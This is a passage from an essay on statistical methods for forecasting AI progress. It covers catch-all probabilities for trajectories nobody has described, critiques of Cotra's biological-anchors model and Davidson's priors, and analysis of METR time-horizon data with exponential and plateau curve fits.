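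With only 20 cases, one more oddity in place of a familiar outcome would raise the estimate to 0.15. How she sorts the cases matters even more. If four of the seven fading trends ran out of money and the other three each faded for a different reason, she could count four categories instead of one. Five kinds of outcome would then occur once, and the estimate would be 0.25. If she describes every case in enough detail, no two are alike and the estimate is 1. The estimate is also 1 for the five misses on Sempere's list, since no two were the same. The imprecise Dirichlet model deals with arbitrary categories by giving a range of probabilities.

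The derivation also assumes that the catches are independent. Dependent cases can make a list look complete when it isn't, and forecasts about AI rely on much the same data, and often on the same few people. If the forecaster finds two studies of each of her 20 trends and enters them as 40 cases, every kind of outcome occurs at least twice. Then $n_1$ is zero, and so is her estimate of the probability of something new, although she has learned nothing.

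### When a search for rivals finds none

Physicists sometimes defend a theory by pointing out that nobody has found another. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2015), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask when this is a good argument. If many alternatives exist, a serious search will probably find one. A failed search is therefore evidence that there are few, and the fewer there are, the more likely the existing theory is to be right. But the search may also have failed because the problem was too hard for the people working on it.

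The theorem behind the no alternatives argument shows that failing to find alternatives to a theory supports the theory under certain assumptions, one of which is that the number of alternatives is independent of how complex the problem is. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, points out this assumption and proves a more general version of the theorem.

How much the failure matters depends on how good the search was. Suppose the forecaster thinks it equally likely that few or many serious trajectories are missing from her list. If few are missing, she would give the catch-all 0.05, and if many are, 0.35, so her prior for it is the familiar 0.20. She then asks a group of experts to spend a year looking for a new trajectory, and they find none. The probability of this is 0.9 if few are missing. If many are missing and the experts are good at searching, it might be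 0.3. Then the probability that few are missing rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the catch-all falls to

$$0.75 \times 0.05 + 0.25 \times 0.35 = 0.125.$$

If the experts search so poorly that they would have had a 0.8 probability of finding no new trajectory even if many were missing, the catch-all's probability falls only to 0.19.

The philosopher Tushar Menon objects that the no alternatives argument makes a significant difference only if people choose implausible priors for the number of alternatives, which he calls gerrymandering. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. *Dawid et al.’s (2015) no alternatives argument* (van Basshuysen, 2015) argues that the proof begs the question against an empiricist, because it can persuade only people who already accept that a theory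 can gain support without new observations. That objection matters less to a forecaster, who has to choose a prior anyway and can use anything relevant to it.

Dawid's reply is harder to apply to AI, which has no long run of successful timeline theories. People also keep finding alternatives. They regularly propose new feedback loops, bottlenecks and delays, some of which change the shape of the curve. In the example, the good experts had a 0.1 chance of finding a new trajectory if few were missing, and a 0.7 chance if many were. If they find one, the probability that many are missing rises to 0.875, and the catch-all's probability rises to about 0.31, before any of it is assigned to the new trajectory.

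### Why "all other problems" gets too little

Forecasters mostly set the catch-all probability by judgement, and experiments on a different subject suggest they will set it too low. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that won't start. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". People estimated how often each would be the cause.

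Students who saw the full tree put about 8 percent of cases under "all other problems" and another 39 percent under the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. A second group saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have put about 47 percent under "all other problems". They put 14 percent there and gave most of the missing probability to the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics did better, but their estimate for "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have.

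Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested explanations for this, including availability (people don't think of causes that aren't in front of them) and ambiguity about which causes belong under which branch. Both mattered. Ambiguity makes the participants' error partly excusable, since someone who assigns a broken starter motor to the battery branch hasn't forgotten it.

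Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler generalized such results in 1994 in what they called support theory. They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description $A$ has some amount of support, $s(A)$, and the judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

If $A$ covers two separate possibilities, $A_1$ and $A_2$, without mentioning them, then $s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$, so spelling out the possibilities can add support but never reduce it. In one study, people gave an average probability of 58 percent that a death was due to natural causes. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three figures added up to 73 percent.

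"None of the named trajectories" mentions no specific possibilities, so support theory predicts that people will give it too little probability. This is a reason to raise $c$, but not by any fixed factor. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two, so even the full tree didn't provide correct probabilities for comparison. Their participants overlooked causes they would have recognized at once, whereas a forecaster may lack the idea of a trajectory altogether. Experiments on familiar car faults can't measure the effect of that.

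Surveys of AI researchers may contain a similar effect. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. The gap is odd because full automation means that machines can do every occupation, and occupations consist of tasks. It was even larger in the previous survey, where the medians were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, according to Sarma and colleagues. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents considered several particular ones and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of obstacles that are only implicit in the phrase "every task".

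Sarma and colleagues argue instead that the gap exists because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But survey respondents were asked to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, so this explanation works only if many of them disregarded the instruction. They may also have understood "task" narrowly and left out the work that connects a job's tasks. Sarma and colleagues report that changing the form of the question without changing the milestone shifts estimates by 10 to 15 years, so question form alone can't account for the 69-year gap. The survey shows that descriptions affect estimates a great deal, but not that support theory is the reason.

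### Cotra's remainder

In an influential forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) assigned a probability to "none of the above". She asked when somebody would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She considered six hypotheses about how many FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations, the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Each hypothesis starts from a biological quantity, called an anchor.

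| Hypothesis | What the computation resembles | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one human brain growing up | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | a roughly brain-sized network learning from tasks of seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | the brain-sized network, with tasks of hours or days | 30% |
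| Long-horizon neural network | the brain-sized network, with tasks of months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |
| Remainder | more than evolution | 10% |

Cotra counted a hypothesis as correct if the requirement fell within its range, regardless of how researchers met it. Her six hypotheses are, in effect, ranges of numbers rather than descriptions of how AI might develop. They are complete in one respect, because the requirement must fall either within the range they cover or above it.

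She thought a remainder of 25 percent would be defensible, but she couldn't see how anyone would defend 50 percent or more. Machine learning had already done well at some of what animals evolved to do, with vastly less computation. The whole training run of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, used less computation than she attributed to one second of evolution. Evolution was also wasteful, since nothing limited animal populations to the size that would have minimized computation.

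When Cotra turned the requirements into dates, she assumed that the remainder meant no transformative AI before 2100, so every trajectory in it is slow. At the fast end, she gave almost no probability to requirements below AlphaStar's $10^{23}$ FLOP and reduced the probability of requirements up to $10^{27}$, because a company would probably have trained a transformative system already if so little compute were enough.

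Her best-guess model gave a median in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, suggests that this was too late and puts the current range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Nobody can score the forecast properly until the milestone arrives, but its inputs are easier to check.

The remainder wasn't the cause of the miss. Cotra's model, which had a remainder of 10 percent, gave transformative AI a probability of about 47 percent by 2050. Without the remainder, this would have been $0.47/0.9$, or about 52 percent. A remainder of 25 percent would have lowered it to about 39 percent and made her forecast even later, because she had assumed that trajectories nobody had described would be slow.

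The largest error was in how quickly better algorithms improve training efficiency. Astral Codex Ten puts Cotra's assumption at about 30 percent a year and the actual rate at about 200 percent. With smaller errors included, Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation, which counts both additional hardware and better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 600 and 140,000.

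Cotra's main source was a paper which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for something that nobody has built. Later research found that measured progress varies by a factor of ten between easy tasks, like matching AlexNet, and hard ones. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

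Cotra set a separate rate of algorithmic progress for each hypothesis, but all the rates rested on the same thin evidence and were too low. Spreading probability over six hypotheses gives no protection against an error they all share. The weights mattered little. Astral Codex Ten finds that keeping only the hypothesis of a brain-sized network with tasks of hours to days barely changes the estimates. Changing the other settings mattered much more. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives Cotra's probabilities for 2036 as 2 percent with conservative settings, 18 percent with her best guesses and 45 percent with aggressive ones. Removing the remainder would have raised the 18 percent only to 20.

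The economist David Roodman, who reviewed the draft in 2020, objected instead that averaging the hypotheses threw away information, because they all estimate the same quantity. He thought a Bayesian should multiply the distributions and rescale the result. Suppose one hypothesis puts the requirement at $10^{31}$ FLOP and another at $10^{37}$, each with a standard deviation of 2 in the exponent. Averaging them gives two humps and a standard deviation of 3.6, while multiplying them gives one hump at $10^{34}$ and a standard deviation of 1.4.

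Multiplying the two distributions would be right if they were independent measurements, like readings from two thermometers in the same room, but Cotra's hypotheses are rivals. If AI needs to learn either from tasks lasting seconds or from tasks lasting years, being unsure which is not evidence that it needs tasks lasting days. Multiplying would also have removed most of the probability at the extremes, where a forecaster who worries about surprises wants to keep some. Roodman makes a stronger point when he asks how the frameworks could be reconciled, and he came to prefer a single model that combined parts of several.

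Cotra's remainder would have been more useful if she had put some of it on early dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, gave a reason to do so at the time, arguing that if the current approach would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a faster one before then. So far they have not needed to, because the current approach progressed faster than Cotra expected. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, expected that unmodelled factors could make transformative AI arrive later or earlier. Training data for crucial tasks might be extremely hard to get, or an idea from neuroscience might make huge training runs unnecessary. He therefore used Cotra's work to judge which probabilities would be surprising, and put the chance of transformative AI at 50 percent by 2060 and two thirds by 2100.

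### Forecasting without describing trajectories

Tom Davidson, who worked with Cotra at the funder Open Philanthropy, avoided listing scenarios. His 2021 report, which Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, treats AI research as a series of attempts at artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and all have failed so far. The calculation includes trajectories nobody has described, because every trajectory either reaches AGI in a given year or doesn't.

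Laplace's rule makes a poor starting point here. It would have given the researchers who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 a 50 percent chance of success in their first year, and 91 percent within ten. Davidson replaced it with a more general rule. If $p_1$ is the probability of success on the first attempt and $v$ sets how strongly the forecaster holds to it, then after $n$ failures the probability for the next attempt is

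$$\frac{v}{v/p_1 + n}.$$

For most of the report he used $v = 1$. With $p_1 = 1/300$ and one attempt per calendar year, the 65 failures from 1956 to 2021 lower the probability for the next year to 1 in 365. The probability for the 15 years to 2036 is about 4 percent, which matches his central estimate for this version. He also counted attempts by growth in research effort, which gave 8 percent. Counting them by growth in the computation behind the largest AI system gave 15 percent. His overall figure was 8 percent by 2036.

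This method avoids describing trajectories but requires choosing which cases to use for comparison. Davidson estimated $p_1$ from other ambitious technologies, inventions that transformed society, and how long mathematical conjectures stayed open. A different selection would give a different answer, and Epoch AI describes this choice as the most important part of the framework.

The method also doesn't account for how close AI has come to AGI. In the calendar-year version, every year without AGI counts as one more failure, however much progress AI made that year. Five more failures reduce the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 to 2.6 percent. In 2022 Epoch AI listed the method's high near-term probabilities as a weakness, saying they were too high because AI was then nowhere near AGI. The same omission could now make those probabilities too low.

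Even so, a forecaster can use Davidson's approach to set $y$, the probability of the milestone under the catch-all, at 0.08. The 0.32 to 0.52 range from the start of the section then becomes about 0.34. Davidson's 8 percent isn't really a probability given that both named hypotheses are false, because it also covers fast growth and plateaus. But using it makes the forecaster's assumption about unknown trajectories explicit, and she can replace it with a better one. Treating all unknown trajectories as too slow, as Cotra did, amounts to setting $y = 0$.

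### Setting the catch-all aside

The remaining option is to make a forecast that applies only if some condition holds. Sempere's example is Nate Silver's forecast of the 2024 American presidential election, which gave the probability that Biden would win if he ran against Trump. Biden then withdrew, so the forecast no longer applied. Sempere thinks stating such conditions clearly is a good habit but doesn't solve the underlying problem.

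The AI Futures Project makes conditional forecasts when it leaves out deliberate slowdowns and asks how soon a milestone would arrive if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. An unconditional forecast has to include those slowdowns. Suppose a milestone has a 50 percent chance by some date without a slowdown and a 10 percent chance with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30 percent. The unconditional probability is $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.38$. Assuming no slowdown doesn't rule out unknown technical trajectories, so the 50 percent estimate still has to account for them.

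*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey of a panel of experts. Their median probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists was 80 percent. Their median date, conditional on this happening, was 2050. Together, these figures suggest a probability of about $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$ that AGI arrives by 2050, so quoting 2050 as the experts' even-odds date ignores the condition.

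The 40 percent is only approximate, because each median can come from a different person. Imagine a panel of three:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.665 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The medians of the two columns are 0.80 and 0.50, and their product is 0.40. But the median of the experts' own probabilities for 2050 is 0.25. That median would be 0.40 if B and C swapped their entries in the second column. The Institute would need to multiply each expert's two answers before taking the median, and it would need each expert's probability for 2050, which a median date alone doesn't supply.

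The 20 percent left for AGI arriving after 2100 or never includes trajectories that people have described in detail, such as a permanent plateau. A trajectory that nobody has thought of could also bring AGI in 2040, and it would count towards the 80 percent for arrival by 2100. The 20 percent is therefore not a catch-all in this report's sense.

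## How well can progress data tell rival growth curves apart?

The forecaster's examples used invented likelihoods. To calculate real ones, she needs a measure of capability with no built-in maximum, a curve for each hypothesis, and an estimate of the measurement noise. Many recent forecasts use METR's time horizon as the measure.

### From tasks to a trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person about 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes 8 hours. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and for each agent the researchers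 fitted a logistic curve,

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, and $h$ and $\beta$ are chosen to match the agent's results. When $t = h$, the probability of success is $1/2$, so $h$ is the *50% time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the agent completes half the time. The other parameter, $\beta$, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the factor is five, $\beta = \ln 4/\ln 5 \approx 0.86$, and an agent with a two-hour horizon completes 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of 10-hour tasks.

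A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they can do. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

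Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date for 12 leading models and fitted a straight line, which is an exponential curve on an ordinary scale. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). The line accounted for at least 96% of the variation in log horizons. A straight line on the ordinary scale and a hyperbola both fitted poorly.

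They declined to fit two other curves, a double exponential and an S-shaped curve, because 12 data points were too few. A double exponential includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can always fit at least as well. An S-shaped curve looks like an exponential until it begins to level off, and METR adds that when only the early part is visible, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

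The slope of the line is more certain than the horizon of any one model. Tasks that take people equally long vary a lot in difficulty for AI, so a suite that includes easy ones raises every model's measured horizon and leaves the slope nearly unchanged. The slope also matters more for forecasting. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, Kwa and colleagues calculated that the old trend would reach one month of work (167 hours) in 4.8 years. A true horizon half as long would add 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

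### Which exponential?

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to the suite, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It then remeasured 14 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Original suite | Suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
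| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

These estimates predate 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. The longest horizon so far is that of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report in The Decoder, puts that horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

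The doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts:

| Models released since | Original suite | Suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For the first row, METR had to keep its old measurements of the three earliest models. If growth continues from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, the horizon reaches one month of work in early 2027 at the fastest of the new rates and in mid-2028 at the slowest. Both forecasts use straight lines fitted to overlapping data.

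The shorter doubling times could mean that growth is faster than exponential, or that it sped up for a while. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues for the second. It attributes the speedup to AI companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Once this spending takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets, it can't keep growing so fast, so the trend will probably slow in 2026 or 2027 without reaching a plateau.

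### A plateau that fitted better

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. Using 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they fitted a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve

$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2),$$

where $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. Growth in minutes per day is fastest at the inflection point, which they placed on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. In minutes, those are typical errors of about 5 and 18.

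This comparison favours the sigmoid in two ways. First, the errors are measured on the same 15 models that Ge and colleagues used to fit the sigmoid, which has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two. Second, they fitted the sigmoid to minimize errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to minimize errors in the logarithm of the horizon. If a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of 2, that tenfold mistake adds only 0.09 to the sum of squared errors in minutes. A 10% mistake about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, adds about 300. In logarithms, the GPT-2 mistake adds nearly 600 times as much as the other.

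Extending the sigmoid backwards shows the difference. Since $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, a sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection. On the original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes seven weeks before the inflection date of 6 June 2025, and Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes five weeks after it. The curve must therefore pass through roughly 100 minutes on that date, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes. If it also passes through GPT-4o's 9.2 minutes in May 2024, it gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.2 milliseconds. METR's figure was 2 seconds, ten thousand times longer, but the error is only about 2 seconds, so it hardly affects a score that measures error in minutes.

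The ceiling also makes the sigmoid easy to test. In December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. That estimate is well above 200 minutes, although its interval, 110 to 1,268 minutes, includes the ceiling. This overlap supports the sigmoid less than it seems to, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. An unusually easy suite would also have raised the horizons of o3 and Grok 4, which would have raised the ceiling.

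Mythos Preview's result rules out a sigmoid that levels off near 200 minutes, even after allowing for the new suite. The change of suite raised o3's horizon by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%. Raising that 200-minute ceiling by the same percentages gives 260 to 310 minutes, but the lower end of Mythos Preview's interval is 510 minutes.

### Plateaus that remain possible

Ge and colleagues never rested their case on that one curve. Their main proposal was that AI capability is the product of two technologies: the base model and reasoning, which here means training a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Each technology follows its own sigmoid:

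$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big),$$

where $b$ is the base model's contribution and $r$ is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models that don't use it. When they fitted this to the results on individual tasks, the inflection for base models came out at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, growth looked exponential because reasoning took off just as base models were levelling off, and it will continue only if a third technology arrives in time.

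They also proved a theorem about a simplified version that multiplies several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections. The product grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last inflection. Each technology adds to the growth rate until it saturates, so in this version growth can only slow down. METR's data show growth speeding up after 2024. The fitted model can fit this speedup because its factor for reasoning stays at 1 until reasoning models appear, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

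The two-part model had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 340 for METR's model. But the two-part model has six parameters, and Ge and colleagues say the comparison isn't rigorous. They say continued exponential growth is plausible and offer their model as an alternative that deserves equal consideration.

Forecasters have trouble choosing between the two-part model and METR's curve because the two separate only after the suite can no longer measure the strongest models reliably. They give similar horizons until about 3 July 2026, when the two-part model levels off. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new suite "nearly saturated", and METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours on 8 May. The last point on the plot, Mythos Preview, was added the same day, eight weeks before the curves separated.

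That last point also fits neither curve well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calculates that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. At the same rate, the horizon would have been under 9 hours in early May, near the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview. So the horizon probably rose faster than both the old trend and a two-part model that was still following that trend.

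Faster growth doesn't rule out a later plateau, however. Suppose an exponential curve and a sigmoid with ceiling $K$ start out with the same growth. By the time the exponential reaches $h$, the sigmoid has reached

$$\frac{h}{1 + h/K}.$$

The next table compares several ceilings at the moment the exponential reaches 16 hours.

| Ceiling of the sigmoid | Its horizon at that moment | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
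| 16 hours | 8.0 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a work week) | 11.4 hours | 29% |
| 167 hours (a work month) | 14.6 hours | 9% |
| 2,000 hours (a work year) | 15.9 hours | 1% |

On the new suite, the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about half its estimated horizon to more than twice that estimate, so even the 50% shortfall in the first row is only about as large as the margin of error. The later plateaus would be undetectable, but they matter a great deal to forecasters because an AI that levels off at a week of work has very different effects from one that reaches a year.

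Discarding the longest time horizons avoids bad measurements but makes a late plateau even harder to detect. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an October analysis of how coding agents affect the software business, leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours and extends METR's trend to a work week, month and year. It describes the resulting dates as extrapolations that hold if the trend continues. Its uncertainty bands come from resampling the models, so they don't account for the possibility that the curve has a different shape.

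### A scale that may bend

A curve can also bend because of the scale used to measure it. METR's logistic fit assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they fitted

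$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})} = \alpha - \beta f(\log t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the ability of the particular AI, and $f$ is a flexible rising curve, the same for all of them, that converts human time into difficulty. They found $f$ close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task is hardly harder for AI than a 2-minute one, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than the next tenfold step.

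To check this, they divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. Their estimates scored better than METR's method on all 12 of their accuracy measures. The comparison used a slightly better version of that method, taken from METR's March 2026 study of its modelling assumptions. Most of the gain was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

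If a model's success rate hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a small change in its results can greatly shift the task length at which it succeeds half the time. When METR changed its task suite, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes the steeper trend since 2023 to lower estimates for old models like this one and higher estimates for recent ones. Some of the apparent acceleration therefore depends on horizons in the range where they are hardest to estimate.

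Nguyen and Fithian accept that measured horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each AI's ability $\alpha$ instead, after rescaling it, the points almost coincided with METR's. But they see no reason why $f$ should stay straight beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest present tasks. If difficulty rose steeply beyond a day, steady gains in ability would look like a plateau in the time horizon, and if it flattened out, the same gains would look like an explosion. A forecaster would need to know $f$ at those lengths before she could attribute a bend in the time horizon to AI progress.

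They also found that repeated attempts are less informative than they appear. If attempts were independent, an AI's runs on a given task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but this happened 83% of the time. Running each model more often on the same tasks would therefore do little to tell the curves apart.

### How soon could anyone detect acceleration?

So far the difficulty has come from noisy measurements and short records. Li and colleagues, whose equation for AI that improves AI appeared at the start, asked how long it would take to recognize acceleration with nearly perfect information. They imagined an observer who sees every improvement to the software and the exact time it arrives. Under steady exponential growth, improvements arrive at a constant average rate. Under accelerating growth, each one increases the rate of the next by a factor of $e^\ell$. For improvements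 of relative size $s$ and growth exponent $\varepsilon$,

$$\ell = \varepsilon \ln(1+s).$$

After $k$ improvements, the two rates differ by a factor of $e^{k\ell}$. The first few waiting times therefore contain almost no evidence, and later ones contain more and more. When $\ell$ is small, the next waiting time adds about $(k\ell)^2/2$ to the expected logarithm of the Bayes factor in favour of the true hypothesis. Adding this up over $n$ waiting times gives about $\ell^2 n^3/6$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\ell^2 n^3/3}$. If the observer picks whichever hypothesis the Bayes factor favours, she makes a mistake only when it lands at least

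$$\frac{\ell^2 n^3/6}{\sqrt{\ell^2 n^3/3}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ell^2 n^3}{12}}$$

standard deviations below its mean. To keep the probability of that to a chosen level, this number must equal the corresponding normal quantile $z$, which is 1.645 for 5%. Solving for $n$ gives Li and colleagues' cube-root law:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{12 z^2}{\ell^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.39$ and improvements of 10% each, $\ell = 0.39 \times \ln 1.1 = 0.037$ and $n \approx 29$. The formula is exact only as $\ell$ approaches zero, and the true minimum here is 30. Because of the cube root, acceleration that is eight times weaker requires only four times as many improvements.

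Li and colleagues also calculated the timing, using the same initial growth rate as in their 17-month illustration. In the table, "time left" is the average time until their model reaches infinity.

| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Average time to decision | Growth in software quality by then | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6-fold | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 17-fold | 5.6 months |
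| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 512-fold | 1.7 months |

It is easier to identify the growth curve in time when progress comes in many small steps than when it comes in a few large ones, even though the observer has to count more steps. Nobody has measured how large a typical improvement is, so these figures are only illustrations too.

The assumptions make the observer's task easier. She knows the original rate of improvement and the exact strength of any acceleration. She knows that the acceleration either began at the start of the record or isn't happening, and she decides only once, after a number of improvements fixed in advance. All improvements are the same size, and the waiting times between them are random and independent. If she didn't know the original rate, Li and colleagues estimate, without proof, that she would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, or roughly 45 in the 10%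 case. If she didn't know the strength of the acceleration, no fixed number would be enough, because the acceleration could always be too weak to notice.

Real observers see model releases rather than individual improvements, and METR's January estimate of the trend since 2023 is based on 11 leading models. The test also considers only two hypotheses, steady growth and accelerating growth. A temporary speed-up from reinforcement learning would shorten the waiting times too, and an observer limited to those two hypotheses could mistake it for the start of an explosion.

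### The Bayes factor from one new model

A forecaster with two complete curves and a figure for the noise can calculate a Bayes factor for a new measurement. Here, the new measurement is Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite. The plateau curve is the sigmoid with a ceiling of 200 minutes, and the steady-growth curve is an exponential that doubles every 196 days. Both pass through 100 minutes on 6 June 2025. For 24 November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, steady growth gives 183 minutes and the plateau gives 158. Although the curves have opposite implications for the long run, they differ by only 25 minutes after almost six months.

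Suppose the measured logarithm varies around the true curve with a normal distribution. In doublings, 289 minutes is 0.66 above steady growth and 0.87 above the plateau, so with a noise of $s$ doublings (one standard deviation) the Bayes factor for steady growth is

$$\exp\left(\frac{0.87^2 - 0.66^2}{2s^2}\right) \approx \exp\left(\frac{0.16}{s^2}\right).$$

| Assumed noise | Where it comes from | Bayes factor for steady growth |
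|---|---|---|
| 0.90 doublings | interval for Opus 4.5, original suite | 1.2 |
| 0.54 doublings | interval for Opus 4.5, suite 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.34 doublings | chosen for comparison | 4 |
| 0.25 doublings | chosen for comparison | 13 |
| 18 minutes at any horizon | typical error of METR's curve in Ge and colleagues' comparison | about 6,000 |

The same measurement and the same two curves can therefore give almost no evidence or overwhelming evidence, depending on how far from the curve the forecaster expects measurements to fall. To get the running example's 4:1 ratio, the forecaster would have to believe that measurements typically fall within about 27% of the curve. METR's intervals are wider than that. They may be too wide for this purpose, because they include the effect of chance in which tasks were selected, which also affected the results for the earlier models that fix the two curves.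 But they don't account for the possibility that a company's new model is ahead of or behind the general trend.

The highest figure, 289 minutes, gives her reason to doubt the noise she assumed. If the noise were 18 minutes, that figure would be almost six standard deviations above steady growth and even further above the plateau. Anyone who trusts that noise estimate should reject both curves before comparing them.

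She can also estimate in advance whether a measurement is worth waiting for. If two curves will differ by $D$ doublings and one of them is true, the median Bayes factor in favour of the true one is $\exp(D^2/2s^2)$. With noise of $s = 0.54$ doublings, she needs a difference of about 1.3 doublings, or a factor of 2.5, for a median of 20:1. When steady growth reaches 16 hours, it differs by 0.13 doublings from a sigmoid that levels off at a month of work, so the median Bayes factor from one new model is 1.03. She would need about 100 independent measurements at that horizon for a median of 20:1, and measurements that use the same 228 tasks aren't independent.

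## What should change when someone describes a new trajectory?

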